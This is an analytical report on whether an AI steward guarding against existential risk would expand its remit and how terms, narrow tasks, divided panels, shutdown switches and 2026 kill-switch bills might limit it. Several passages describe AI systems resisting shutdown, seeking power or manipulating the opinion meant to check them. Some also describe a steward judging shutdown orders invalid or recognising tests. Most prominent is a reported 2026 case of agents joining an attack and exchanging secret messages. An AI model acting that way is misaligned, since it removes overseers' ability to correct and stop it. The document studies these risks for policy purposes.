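A measure that lowers the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. By that arithmetic, a government could imprison 1,000 innocent people for life to carry out such a measure and still save eight lives for each person imprisoned.

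Counting future generations makes the figure far larger. If the population stays at eight billion, each person lives for a century, and humanity could otherwise last another million years, then 80 trillion people have yet to be born. The same one-in-a-million reduction is worth 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. If humanity could last a billion years, the reduction is worth 80 billion lives, ten times the number of people now alive. No harm to living people could outweigh that, so the test of proportionality would permit any measure that achieved the reduction.

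No one can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of catastrophe. A steward that estimated its reduction of the risk at ten in a million instead of one could justify ten times as much harm, and no one could tell from the absence of a catastrophe that the estimate was wrong.

Some of these figures rest on poor assumptions. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that ignore background risk, the risk from everything else that might end humanity. If those other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each century, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries instead of 10,000, and the 80 million lives would fall to 800,000. Thorstad thinks such corrections may weaken the whole case for giving these risks priority. But 800,000 is still a hundred times the figure that counts only people now alive, so correcting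 the calculation does not restore a practical ceiling.

Fixed rights could restore a limit. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, does not let a government suspend the ban on torture even in an emergency, so the ban does not depend on anybody's estimate of the danger. Many defenders of rights concede that it should not hold if torturing one person would save everyone. But a real official would never know that the choice was so simple, which is a good reason to keep the ban absolute in law. Its main weakness is that it limits only the means, so a steward could obey it while watching everyone for ever.

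The calculation should also include the harm a steward could do. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suppose a lasting tyranny would destroy half the value of the future. A steward that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million but raised the risk of such a tyranny by two in a million would then do no good on balance. Larger stakes therefore do not necessarily strengthen the case for a steward, though the example does not prove that a steward would be harmful, since nobody can measure either number.

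A third reply is to distrust very small probabilities. Several theories of rational choice imply that people should stake everything they have on a vanishingly small chance of something better. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson calls this implication fanaticism and says that it is counterintuitive but has seemingly compelling arguments in its favour. Small chances should not simply be ignored, because a thousand separate one-in-a-million reductions add up to about one in a thousand. A better reason to distrust them is that the analysis may be wrong. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that it contains a basic mistake, an estimate of one in a million means very little. But distrusting small probabilities does not help in the dangerous world of the example, where the risk is 5 per cent a year.

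### Can safety override democracy and rights?

One dispute about climate change is whether the need for safety can justify authoritarian power. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, or right to rule. Foundational legitimacy requires keeping citizens safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires using power in ways they can accept, which today usually means democracy and respect for rights. A government can normally do both, but when it cannot, Mittiga thinks safety comes first, because people need to survive before they can live well.

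He describes this as a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarian rule. He says a regime like China's does not become legitimate merely by acting on the climate. Emergency measures must also be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. Under these conditions, he thinks a government might be justified in restricting meat, censoring climate denial, barring some deniers from office and overturning referendums against carbon taxes.

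Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reply that climate change is a crisis but not an emergency. For them, an emergency must be sudden and temporary as well as urgent and dangerous, because emergency powers exist for when there is no time to legislate. With climate change, they write, "There is time to make laws." Those who want to bypass parliament therefore believe that democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot. They add that no single country could claim such powers were necessary, since its efforts would fail unless the other large polluters joined in.

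They also argue that authoritarian governments receive worse information. In China, they write, officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or placed them where the air was clean. Poor information matters even more for a steward, because a necessity test depends on honest reporting of the danger.

In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) says he accepts the necessity test and that his critics have misread him, for example by saying that he wants to bar people with unorthodox climate views from office. His complaint is partly fair, since he had only said when such a ban might be justified, but the idea did come from his own article. He objects that it is arbitrary to require an emergency to be sudden. If astronomers found that an asteroid would probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only decades of joint effort could prevent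 it, he thinks this would be an emergency although it was neither sudden nor brief.

The asteroid example shows that an emergency can last for decades, but not that parliaments should lose their powers in the meantime, since decades are long enough to pass many laws. The danger is also unusually easy to check, because astronomers in any country could track the asteroid and everyone would know when it had missed. Climate change has no such final moment, but thousands of independent scientists measure it. If the danger is a secret plot to build a virus, independent experts can't track it, and there is no clear moment when it ends.

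Lazar and Wallace also argue that democracies do better than authoritarian governments on climate policy, and that the research Mittiga himself cites supports this. Mittiga sees no clear advantage for either kind of government and thinks corruption or economic development may matter more. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues against authoritarianism, like Lazar and Wallace, but finds that fossil-fuel interests can capture both kinds of government. If nobody can show that authoritarian power works better, it fails Mittiga's own test of necessity. In a later article on Mittiga's book, Lazar argues that Mittiga's case fails every step of such a test.

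Mittiga now proposes mass protest to establish citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. In their interview with Szombati (2025), *Why eco authoritarianism is not the solution*, Lazar and Wallace discussed how well-designed emergency legislation could still be useful.

Safety is a matter of degree, which is the deeper problem with giving it priority. Brinkmann (2025), reviewing Mittiga's book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, points out that every society lives with some crime and disorder, and that how much risk to accept is a question for its citizens. That question therefore belongs to contingent legitimacy, which was supposed to give way to safety. Brinkmann finds Mittiga's argument plausible if the alternative is total collapse, but thinks that lesser threats require weighing one good against another more carefully.

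Mittiga's definition of foundational legitimacy makes an existential danger even harder to declare over. In his 2021 article, he suggests that this legitimacy may require a government to be able to respond to critical threats that nobody yet knows about. No government could be sure of meeting that standard, so a preventive authority could always claim that safety still had to come first.

### Dangers that could really end

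Some existential dangers could end, and a good steward would have reason to hope they do. In the dangerous world, a steward that blocks 99 per cent of catastrophes still leaves a 5 per cent chance of one in the first century and a 39 per cent chance within a thousand years. The best reason to accept such a steward is that it gives people time to find something better.

An existential danger might be declared over at the end of a dangerous period. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill doubts that the present is an especially influential time. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticises his arguments. Even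 if Parfit was right, a few centuries is far longer than any emergency power covered in this report has lasted, and people living through the period could not easily tell how much of it remained.

A technical defence would give a clearer end. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost, or when they lose the ability to cause it. He doubts this is possible for nuclear weapons. Defence looks more promising for viruses, because better air filters and faster detection of outbreaks could protect people whatever the attacker intended. Engineers could also test these defences while the steward was still working, without waiting for an attack.

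A defence against viruses would justify closing an office that guards only against viruses. But if the office's mandate covered every dangerous invention anyone might ever make, it could stay open and move on to the next one.

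## Would an AI steward expand its remit?

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) contains the most explicit proposal for a temporary AI steward. Goertzel expects a Singularity, a time when machines become far more intelligent than people and change becomes too fast to predict. Nobody yet knows how to make it turn out well, so he suggests that a less powerful AI could keep the world safe while people work on the problem. He calls it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

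The nanny would be "mildly superhuman", which for Goertzel means perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. Its designers would give it these goals and limits:

- It strongly resists changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
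- It hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death, and the scarcity of goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It stops people from developing any technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
- It avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It listens to thoughtful people who suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

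This remit goes far beyond preventing catastrophe from the first day. Abolishing disease would involve the nanny in all of medicine, and abolishing scarcity would involve it in most of the economy. The rule about technology widens the remit further, because it protects all the other goals, not only human survival. If somebody invented a way to trade goods without the nanny observing, and this made housing harder to distribute, the nanny would have a reason to suppress the invention even if it threatened nobody's life.

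The time limit is also loose. Goertzel says he chose 200 years for convenience, and that if people still had no solution by then, they could relaunch the nanny for another couple of centuries. If they found one after 20 years, they would still have to wait the other 180, whereas Rome expected a dictator who finished early to leave early. In a journal article the following year, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a nanny that would hold off the Singularity "eternally".

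Goertzel acknowledges the drawbacks. He calls the idea odious, compares it to government, and presents it as something to analyse, not as a plan. He answers only "Oops" to his own question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

### Would the nanny leave?

Goertzel responds to the fear that the nanny would make itself a dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law about all intelligent systems. He sees no reason why an AI built to pursue certain goals would exchange them for selfish ones.

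That is a fair answer to the fear that a steward's goals would change, but a steward could keep its goals and still expand its remit if doing so helped it reach them. The reply also assumes that designers can specify the goals. Goertzel had in mind systems with explicitly written goals, and he conceded that the job might be harder with an AI that closely copied the brain and that its designers understood poorly. The harder case is the relevant one today, because leading AI systems learn their behaviour in training and their developers only partly understand how they work.

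Goertzel also answers the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any AI with goals would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Goertzel considers this mainly an evolutionary argument, which applies to systems competing with rough equals. The nanny would have no equals, and part of its task would be to prevent any from arising. This answer is weak because Omohundro's argument is mostly about what a rational agent would do to reach a goal, whether or not it has rivals. An AI that has to remain stronger than everyone else for 200 years must also find and stop possible rivals, which is much of what Omohundro feared.

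Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted the proposal on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. A commenter called jimrandomh found a problem with the handover, which is that the more intelligent AI that is supposed to take control would itself be a threatening technology that people would have to research and prototype. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought Goertzel probably meant to prevent only unauthorised or unsupervised work. But then the nanny would presumably do the authorising, and so control the research that could end its own rule. It would be judge in its own cause, which was Kelsen's objection to Schmitt's president.

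The limit based on majority opinion may not hold either. As jimrandomh pointed out, whether people object to an action depends heavily on how it is presented, and the nanny could influence that. It could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or choose plans too complex for people to understand. If it served people well for decades, most might trust it so much that they objected to nothing. In the Pathogen Office story, parliament approved every expansion without any such manipulation.

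An adviser who can correct the AI nanny's mistakes can also persuade it to make new ones, but if the nanny stops listening, its original mistakes remain. Goertzel accepts that this is a hard problem with no perfect solution.

Richard Kennaway, also on the forum, thought that promising a nanny "just for a while" followed a familiar political pattern. Sir Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. Parliament could refuse to renew the tax, but Goertzel describes no vote that would end the nanny's term early.

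Some critics doubted that the nanny would be easier to build than the friendly superintelligence it was meant to give people time for. Vladimir Nesov thought it looked even harder, because it raised the usual difficulties and also had to fulfil a specific wish. The AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems. Goertzel answers that the nanny would not keep redesigning itself, so engineers would not have to make its goals survive that process. This removes one hard problem, but engineers would still have to describe the task so that a very capable machine does what people meant, which is the most important problem for keeping a mandate narrow.

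Alexey Turchin has since proposed a narrower version without a superintelligence. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would use specialised AI to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, then run a worldwide surveillance system to stop people from building dangerous AI. Specialised software should be easier to control than a superhuman mind. But human officials would run it in secret, and they would have all the usual reasons to keep and extend their power.

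### Motives that an AI may lack

Some causes of mission creep may not affect a machine. An AI has no career to protect and would not enjoy public honours. It also does not need a safe retirement, which Caesar could hardly expect because of his enemies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are pessimistic about handing government to AI, but accept that AI officials, if people managed to control them, would not take bribes or build independent power bases.

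Developers' fear of blame could still make an AI as overcautious as an official who fears for her job, even if the AI itself feared nothing. Developers train an AI partly by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. Suppose they penalise a missed attack 10,000 times as heavily as a needless search, because a missed attack would ruin their company. The AI would learn to search whenever it put the chance of an attack above one in 10,000. If a missed attack is really only 500 times as bad as a needless search, the AI should search only when the chance is above one in 500.

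### Causes that would remain

Vague wording would cause trouble for any interpreter. jimrandomh noted that even an AI that never modifies itself can drift, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it. For example, if doctors began to classify ageing as a disease, a steward that had to abolish disease would have a vast new task even though its instructions had not changed.

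A steward would also control much of the evidence about whether anyone still needed it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on how AI could strengthen American presidents, Rozenshtein (2025) warns that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. He takes the phrase "double black box" from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who uses it for the use, by agencies that keep their work secret, of AI that even its designers cannot fully explain. An overseer with access to the secret files might still not learn why the system had flagged a particular person.

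People would also ask a steward to take on other tasks, so its remit could grow even if it did not try to expand it. A system that can find a hidden virus laboratory can probably find an illegal distillery. Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders the immigration authorities to build a single AI system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts action against them. He argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor violations. Enforcing every law completely would therefore punish people far more than Congress intended, even though the law had not changed. A steward could refuse such requests, but it would then be overruling an elected government.

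People might also become dependent on a steward. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI will probably take over. If a steward inspected laboratories better than people could, governments would have little reason to train human inspectors. A parliament that wanted to retire the steward thirty years later might find that hardly anybody could do its work. Members would then have a sound reason to keep the steward, even if it did nothing to resist being retired.

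### Orders that nobody refuses

Power also has limits because the people who carry out orders can delay or refuse them. Kapp's government fell in 1920 because too few people obeyed it, and in Seoul in 2024 some soldiers were deliberately slow. Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he was a lawyer in the US Department of Justice. Its nearly three million employees can misinterpret instructions or quietly ignore them, and often they don't know what the president wants.

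AI could remove much of this resistance. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video can now do work that used to require 2,000. He also thinks a government could train an AI on a president's speeches and orders and use it to check every memo in every agency against the president's likely wishes. He suggests that the slowness of officials, which believers in strong presidential control regard as a fault, may be "a feature, not a bug". LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which he wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, explains that human subordinates sometimes resist because their incentives differ from the president's.

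Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from officials to everyone a state depends on. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs human guards. A government therefore has to be careful with the groups it recruits its police and army from, because those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. If machines did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, rulers would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

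Their closest real example is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but governments clearly stay responsive for other reasons too. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. A country that automated its government might also keep such institutions, but they would have to work without the pressure citizens can exert by withholding their labour.

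Resistance by officials is sometimes harmful. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, local officials in the South obstructed desegregation for years. Obedient machines would have carried out the ruling faster, but they would also have obeyed the order to drag members of South Korea's National Assembly out of their chamber.

Rozenshtein writes mainly about a human president who commands AI systems. The loss would be greater with an AI steward, because the same AI could decide on a measure and enforce it. Unless its designers had built in some equivalent of refusal, there might be no one who could refuse to carry out the measure, as a colonel can by stopping reinforcements at a bridge.

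### Power as a means to other goals

A steward might also seek more power because power is useful for almost any purpose. Omohundro's argument developed into what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

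Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates several claims. Power may be useful for many goals, but it does not follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

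He also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. Five different scores can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways, each representing a possible goal. Shutdown gets the highest score in 24 of them, and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 96. Staying on is therefore the better choice under four-fifths of the possible goals, simply because it keeps more options open.

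Thorstad's best reply is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In the simplified version, designers replace the single shutdown outcome with 96 harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the machine can never leave. This brings the total to 100 outcomes, and by the same reasoning 96 per cent of goals favour counting sheep. Either designers now have an easy way to make AI safe, or the conclusion is absurd and counting outcomes is a poor guide to what a machine will do. Thorstad adds that developers do not pick an AI's goals by shuffling scores at random. He could in principle have valued robbing an old lady above helping her across the street, but his upbringing made that very unlikely.

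These objections are strong against the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over the world, but weaker against the claim that a steward would expand its remit. Thorstad does not deny that AI agents may seek some power, and a remit can grow a great deal without anything he would count as a catastrophe. A steward's designers would also deliberately give it the goal of stopping other people from doing certain things. More information and a longer term would directly help it do that, so the argument does not need to show that most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power.

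Thorstad's point about competing values still applies to a steward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without needless harm. A steward with the same understanding might see that people who ask for protection against viruses do not want microphones in their bedrooms.

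But an AI can recognise a limit and still cross it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on another company in July 2026, apparently to learn how an automated test would score them, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is very limited evidence about a steward, because the agents were trying to pass a test over a few days and had no lasting authority to extend. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the attack, METR wrote that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

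### The pursuit of certainty

A steward that did not want power could still expand its remit because it had to be sure of success. For example, a steward might have to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1 per cent and be almost sure that it has done so. Suppose the only danger is that somebody is plotting to release a virus from one of 10,000 private workshops. If an undetected plot has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within the year, the steward must keep the chance that one exists below 1 per cent to meet its target.

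Before searching, the steward thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a plot exists. It searches and finds nothing. If such a search finds 91 per cent of plots, the remaining chance by Bayes' rule is (0.10 × 0.09) ÷ (0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90), or 0.99 per cent, which is just low enough.

Now suppose checking a workshop's order records would reveal a plot only nine times out of ten. Even if the steward checked the records of all 10,000 workshops, the remaining chance of a plot would be 1.1 per cent, which is slightly too high. The steward would need a more intrusive method, such as cameras.

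The steward must also be almost sure that it has met the target, and its starting figure of 10 per cent was only an estimate. To be safe, it has to search well enough to meet the target even if the true figure is higher:

| Chance that a plot exists before the search | Share of plots the search must be able to find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

The more confident the steward has to be, the more closely it must watch. Its evidence also goes out of date, because somebody could start a new plot the day after a search. A sensible plotter would avoid the 10,000 workshops, so the steward would have a reason to search garages and ships as well. It would therefore reach more people and use harsher methods while following its instructions exactly.

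The example leaves out the harm that surveillance does. A steward that took this harm into account would stop at some point, and so would one whose designers accepted a lower level of confidence. But somebody would have to decide how much privacy people should give up to reduce the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point. When billions could die, almost any reduction in risk can seem worth the loss of privacy. A human agency with the same instructions would probably run out of inspectors long before it could find 99 per cent of plots, but an AI might not.

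## What limits could be written into an AI steward or into powers over AI?

Most constitutional limits on human rulers have an equivalent for an AI steward. Designers could give it a short term that people must renew, a narrow task, and an off switch that it accepts. They could also divide its work among separate systems and make it seek consent before acting. Nobody has built a steward, so the evidence on these limits comes from human institutions and from much weaker AI. Politicians are also drafting emergency powers over AI companies, and those powers need many of the same limits.

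### Terms and renewals

Engineers could build a time limit into an AI steward's hardware, whereas a limit written into a statute needs somebody to enforce it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recounts a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. In a similar plan reposted on Slashdot, a regulator would renew each licence periodically, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop. A steward running on such chips would have a sunset clause that took effect without a court enforcing it.

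The licence could last five years, far less than the 200 that Goertzel suggested, and require an assembly's vote for each renewal. At each vote, members would have to choose between five more years of the steward and no protection at all. France's parliament faced a milder version of that choice and extended its emergency six times. Letting the powers lapse separately, with the harshest first, would be better because members could end searches of homes but keep the checks on order records.

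Members also need to know that people could manage without the steward. Parliament could require human inspectors to carry out a tenth of all inspections. This would cost money, but it would preserve the inspectors' skills and show whether their findings match the steward's.

The hardware lock has its own weaknesses. A steward that controlled chip factories could make chips without the lock. Criminals might attack the licensing system, a risk noted in the plan on Slashdot, and whoever issued the licences could threaten to switch off everybody's protection.

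### A task that is hard to stretch

A Roman dictator received one stated task, and the tribunes held Lucius Manlius to his. Designers could similarly limit an AI steward by giving it a list of acts to stop instead of a result to achieve. A steward told to keep the risk of an engineered pandemic below 0.1 per cent a year has a reason to search everywhere, unlike one told to report anyone who assembles one of forty listed viruses. Designers could also cap the number of inspections, for example at 200 of the country's 10,000 workshops a month, much as a shortage of inspectors limits a human agency.

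The list and the cap both deliberately allow some danger. A sensible attacker would choose a virus that isn't among the forty listed, so somebody must be able to add to the list, and that person controls how wide the mandate is. If the steward proposed additions and a busy committee approved them, the list could grow as steadily as the FBI's list of suspect groups did. Voters would probably want a higher cap after a near miss. Both limits are still useful because each expansion would require a decision that outsiders could see.

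### Dividing the work

In Iraq, United Nations inspectors looked for weapons and governments decided what to do about them. A steward's designers could copy this by having one AI read the records, a human panel decide, and a second AI carry out the decision. Neither AI could both identify a suspected threat and act on it, because the first would have no power to act and the second would have no access to the records.

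This fails if the separate systems cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that more than 1,000 of them got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, one of which read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These agents all came from one company. Systems from rival companies might cooperate less readily, but nobody has tested this with anything like a steward.

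A human panel can make mistakes, so the steward could need the consent of several. Suppose that three panels consider every proposed raid. Each panel wrongly approves one in ten unjustified raids and wrongly refuses one in ten justified ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the results depend on the voting rule:

| Rule | Unjustified raids approved | Justified raids approved |
|---|---|---|
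| One panel decides | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three panels stops more unjustified raids than a single panel does, and blocks fewer justified ones. Requiring all three to approve stops almost every unjustified raid but also blocks more than a quarter of the justified ones, a problem the Security Council's veto shares. Using several panels helps less if they all rely on the steward's account, because a false account that convinces one will probably convince the others. The FISA court had the same difficulty. Bostrom's structured transparency also depends on the parties being independent.

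Getting consent from several panels takes time, and some attacks may leave only hours to respond. Designers could let the steward hold a suspicious shipment for two days on its own authority and require consent for anything longer or harsher.

### Accepting shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

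The code is for commercial products, but its ranking addresses a conflict that any steward would face. A steward whose highest goal was to prevent catastrophe would have a reason to treat its own shutdown as a danger. If accepting shutdown ranks above preventing catastrophe, the steward should stop even when it expects a bad result.

The nearest human equivalent to a shutdown switch is a commission that the people who granted it can withdraw. Cromwell held one and decided that it was too early to hand back his power. An AI steward could likewise accept shutdown in principle but judge a particular order invalid. It could not obey every shutdown order, because a plotter who stole the right codes would switch it off before doing anything else. For this reason, Neyman's watchman would resist any shutdown that did not follow an agreed procedure. But the governing council might vote four to three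 to stop the steward while one member's appointment was in dispute. If the steward decided whether that vote counted, it would be judging its own case.

An outside switch can stop an AI without relying on the AI's judgement. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Such a switch depends on computers that the agent does not control, but a steward with access to computers all over the world might control them.

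### A steward stronger than its enforcers

A steward stronger than everyone else combined could ignore the licence, the panels and the switch. Even powerful human rulers have depended on other people, as Kapp did on civil servants and Yoon did on soldiers. The only limits left would be those the designers had built into the steward.

A built-in commitment has some advantages over outside force. Engineers can test an AI steward many times before giving it any power, which the Romans could not do with Sulla or Caesar before making them dictators. Engineers can also try to build a steward that has no desire for honours or revenge.

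However, tests can justify only limited confidence. Suppose engineers stage 1,000 shutdowns and the steward accepts all of them. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 0.3 per cent of shutdown orders. If people ordered a real shutdown once a year for a century, a refusal rate of 0.3 per cent would mean a 26 per cent chance of at least one refusal. A single refusal could end human control if nobody could overrule the steward. The calculation also assumes that the real orders resemble the staged ones, but a capable steward might recognise a test, and no test can safely reproduce a situation in which people have actually lost the ability to stop it.

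Outside force can also correct a mistake in the rules. If the designers defined "catastrophe" badly, a perfectly faithful steward would apply the bad definition for as long as it operated. Voters can remove a government without first persuading it that its instructions were wrong.

It would therefore be safer not to build a steward that is stronger than all the world's governments combined. A steward that guards against small groups only has to be stronger than those groups. People could keep armies, power stations and chip factories out of its control. Goertzel's nanny would exceed these limits because it would have its own robot factories. Neyman's watchman is harder to limit because it must be able to defeat any major power to stop invasions. It need not be able to defeat all of them at once, but rival governments might not unite against it in time.

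### Emergency powers over AI

Courts and voters can hold governments to limits on their power over AI companies if legislators write those limits down. The United States has already used such a power without clear limits. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The department applied existing export control law in a new way.

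Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He argues that the government has enormous power over leading AI systems and no coherent standard for using it. An article in *War on the Rocks* calls for a review process that is better protected from political pressure and applies to every developer.

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would give powers like this their own legal basis. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations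 for new state laws, set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | What an AI system is able to do | An emergency |
| Holder | Secretary of Homeland Security | A new cabinet-level agency | The state |
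| Scope | Costly AI systems from companies with large AI revenue | Every person and organisation | AI companies, including their use of AI to build AI |
| Expiry | None | None for the ban; the pause ends once the agency has rules | For legislators to set |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court; report to Congress | None in the official summary | For legislators to set |

### What would trigger these powers

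The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's trigger is much wider. It covers unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also covers an AI that conceals a single action from a monitoring system, or that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is harmed. On a literal reading, a chatbot that flattered customers to win better ratings might qualify.

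The Sanders–Casar bill would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies could argue for years about whether models already on sale meet this standard. A narrower part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover a superintelligent steward, so anyone who thinks humanity will need one has a reason to oppose the bill.

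California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This is the best of the three triggers, because officials would step in only after the company failed to act. The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Officials could use that power without an accident having occurred, and it has no obvious end, so it is closer to the open-ended mandates that tend to grow.

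Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill names the official responsible, but its list of incidents still leaves it unclear when a shutdown would be justified. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how China could prepare for AI emergencies by testing models for dangerous abilities before release and planning a set of measures for each level of danger. This could make the triggers clearer and leave officials less to improvise, although somebody would still have to choose the levels and keep the tests up to date.

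### Declaring an emergency early

Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He still takes the possibility of a real AI emergency seriously, and *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) studies how state governments could continue after one.

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. This had no legal force, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare one. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders's bill has not moved since it reached a Senate committee in September, and that he will try again in January, when Democrats control both houses.

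Sanders's speech is only partly an example of what Frazier fears. He used the language of emergency to ask Congress for an ordinary law, with a debate and a vote. But Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he also accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said "I would rather be safe than sorry". That reasoning would justify every later renewal equally well. The same declaration by a president would unlock existing powers at once, and Congress would struggle to end the emergency.

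### How the powers would end

The Lieu–Moran bill sets no end date for the shutdown power or for any order made under it. It initially covers systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The Secretary must update by rule each year which systems and companies the law covers, so the official who gives the orders could widen the power without a vote in Congress.

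The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until the new agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models, but the bill sets no deadline for this. If the Senate refused to confirm the agency's head, or the agency took six years to write the rules, the pause would continue without a vote to extend it.

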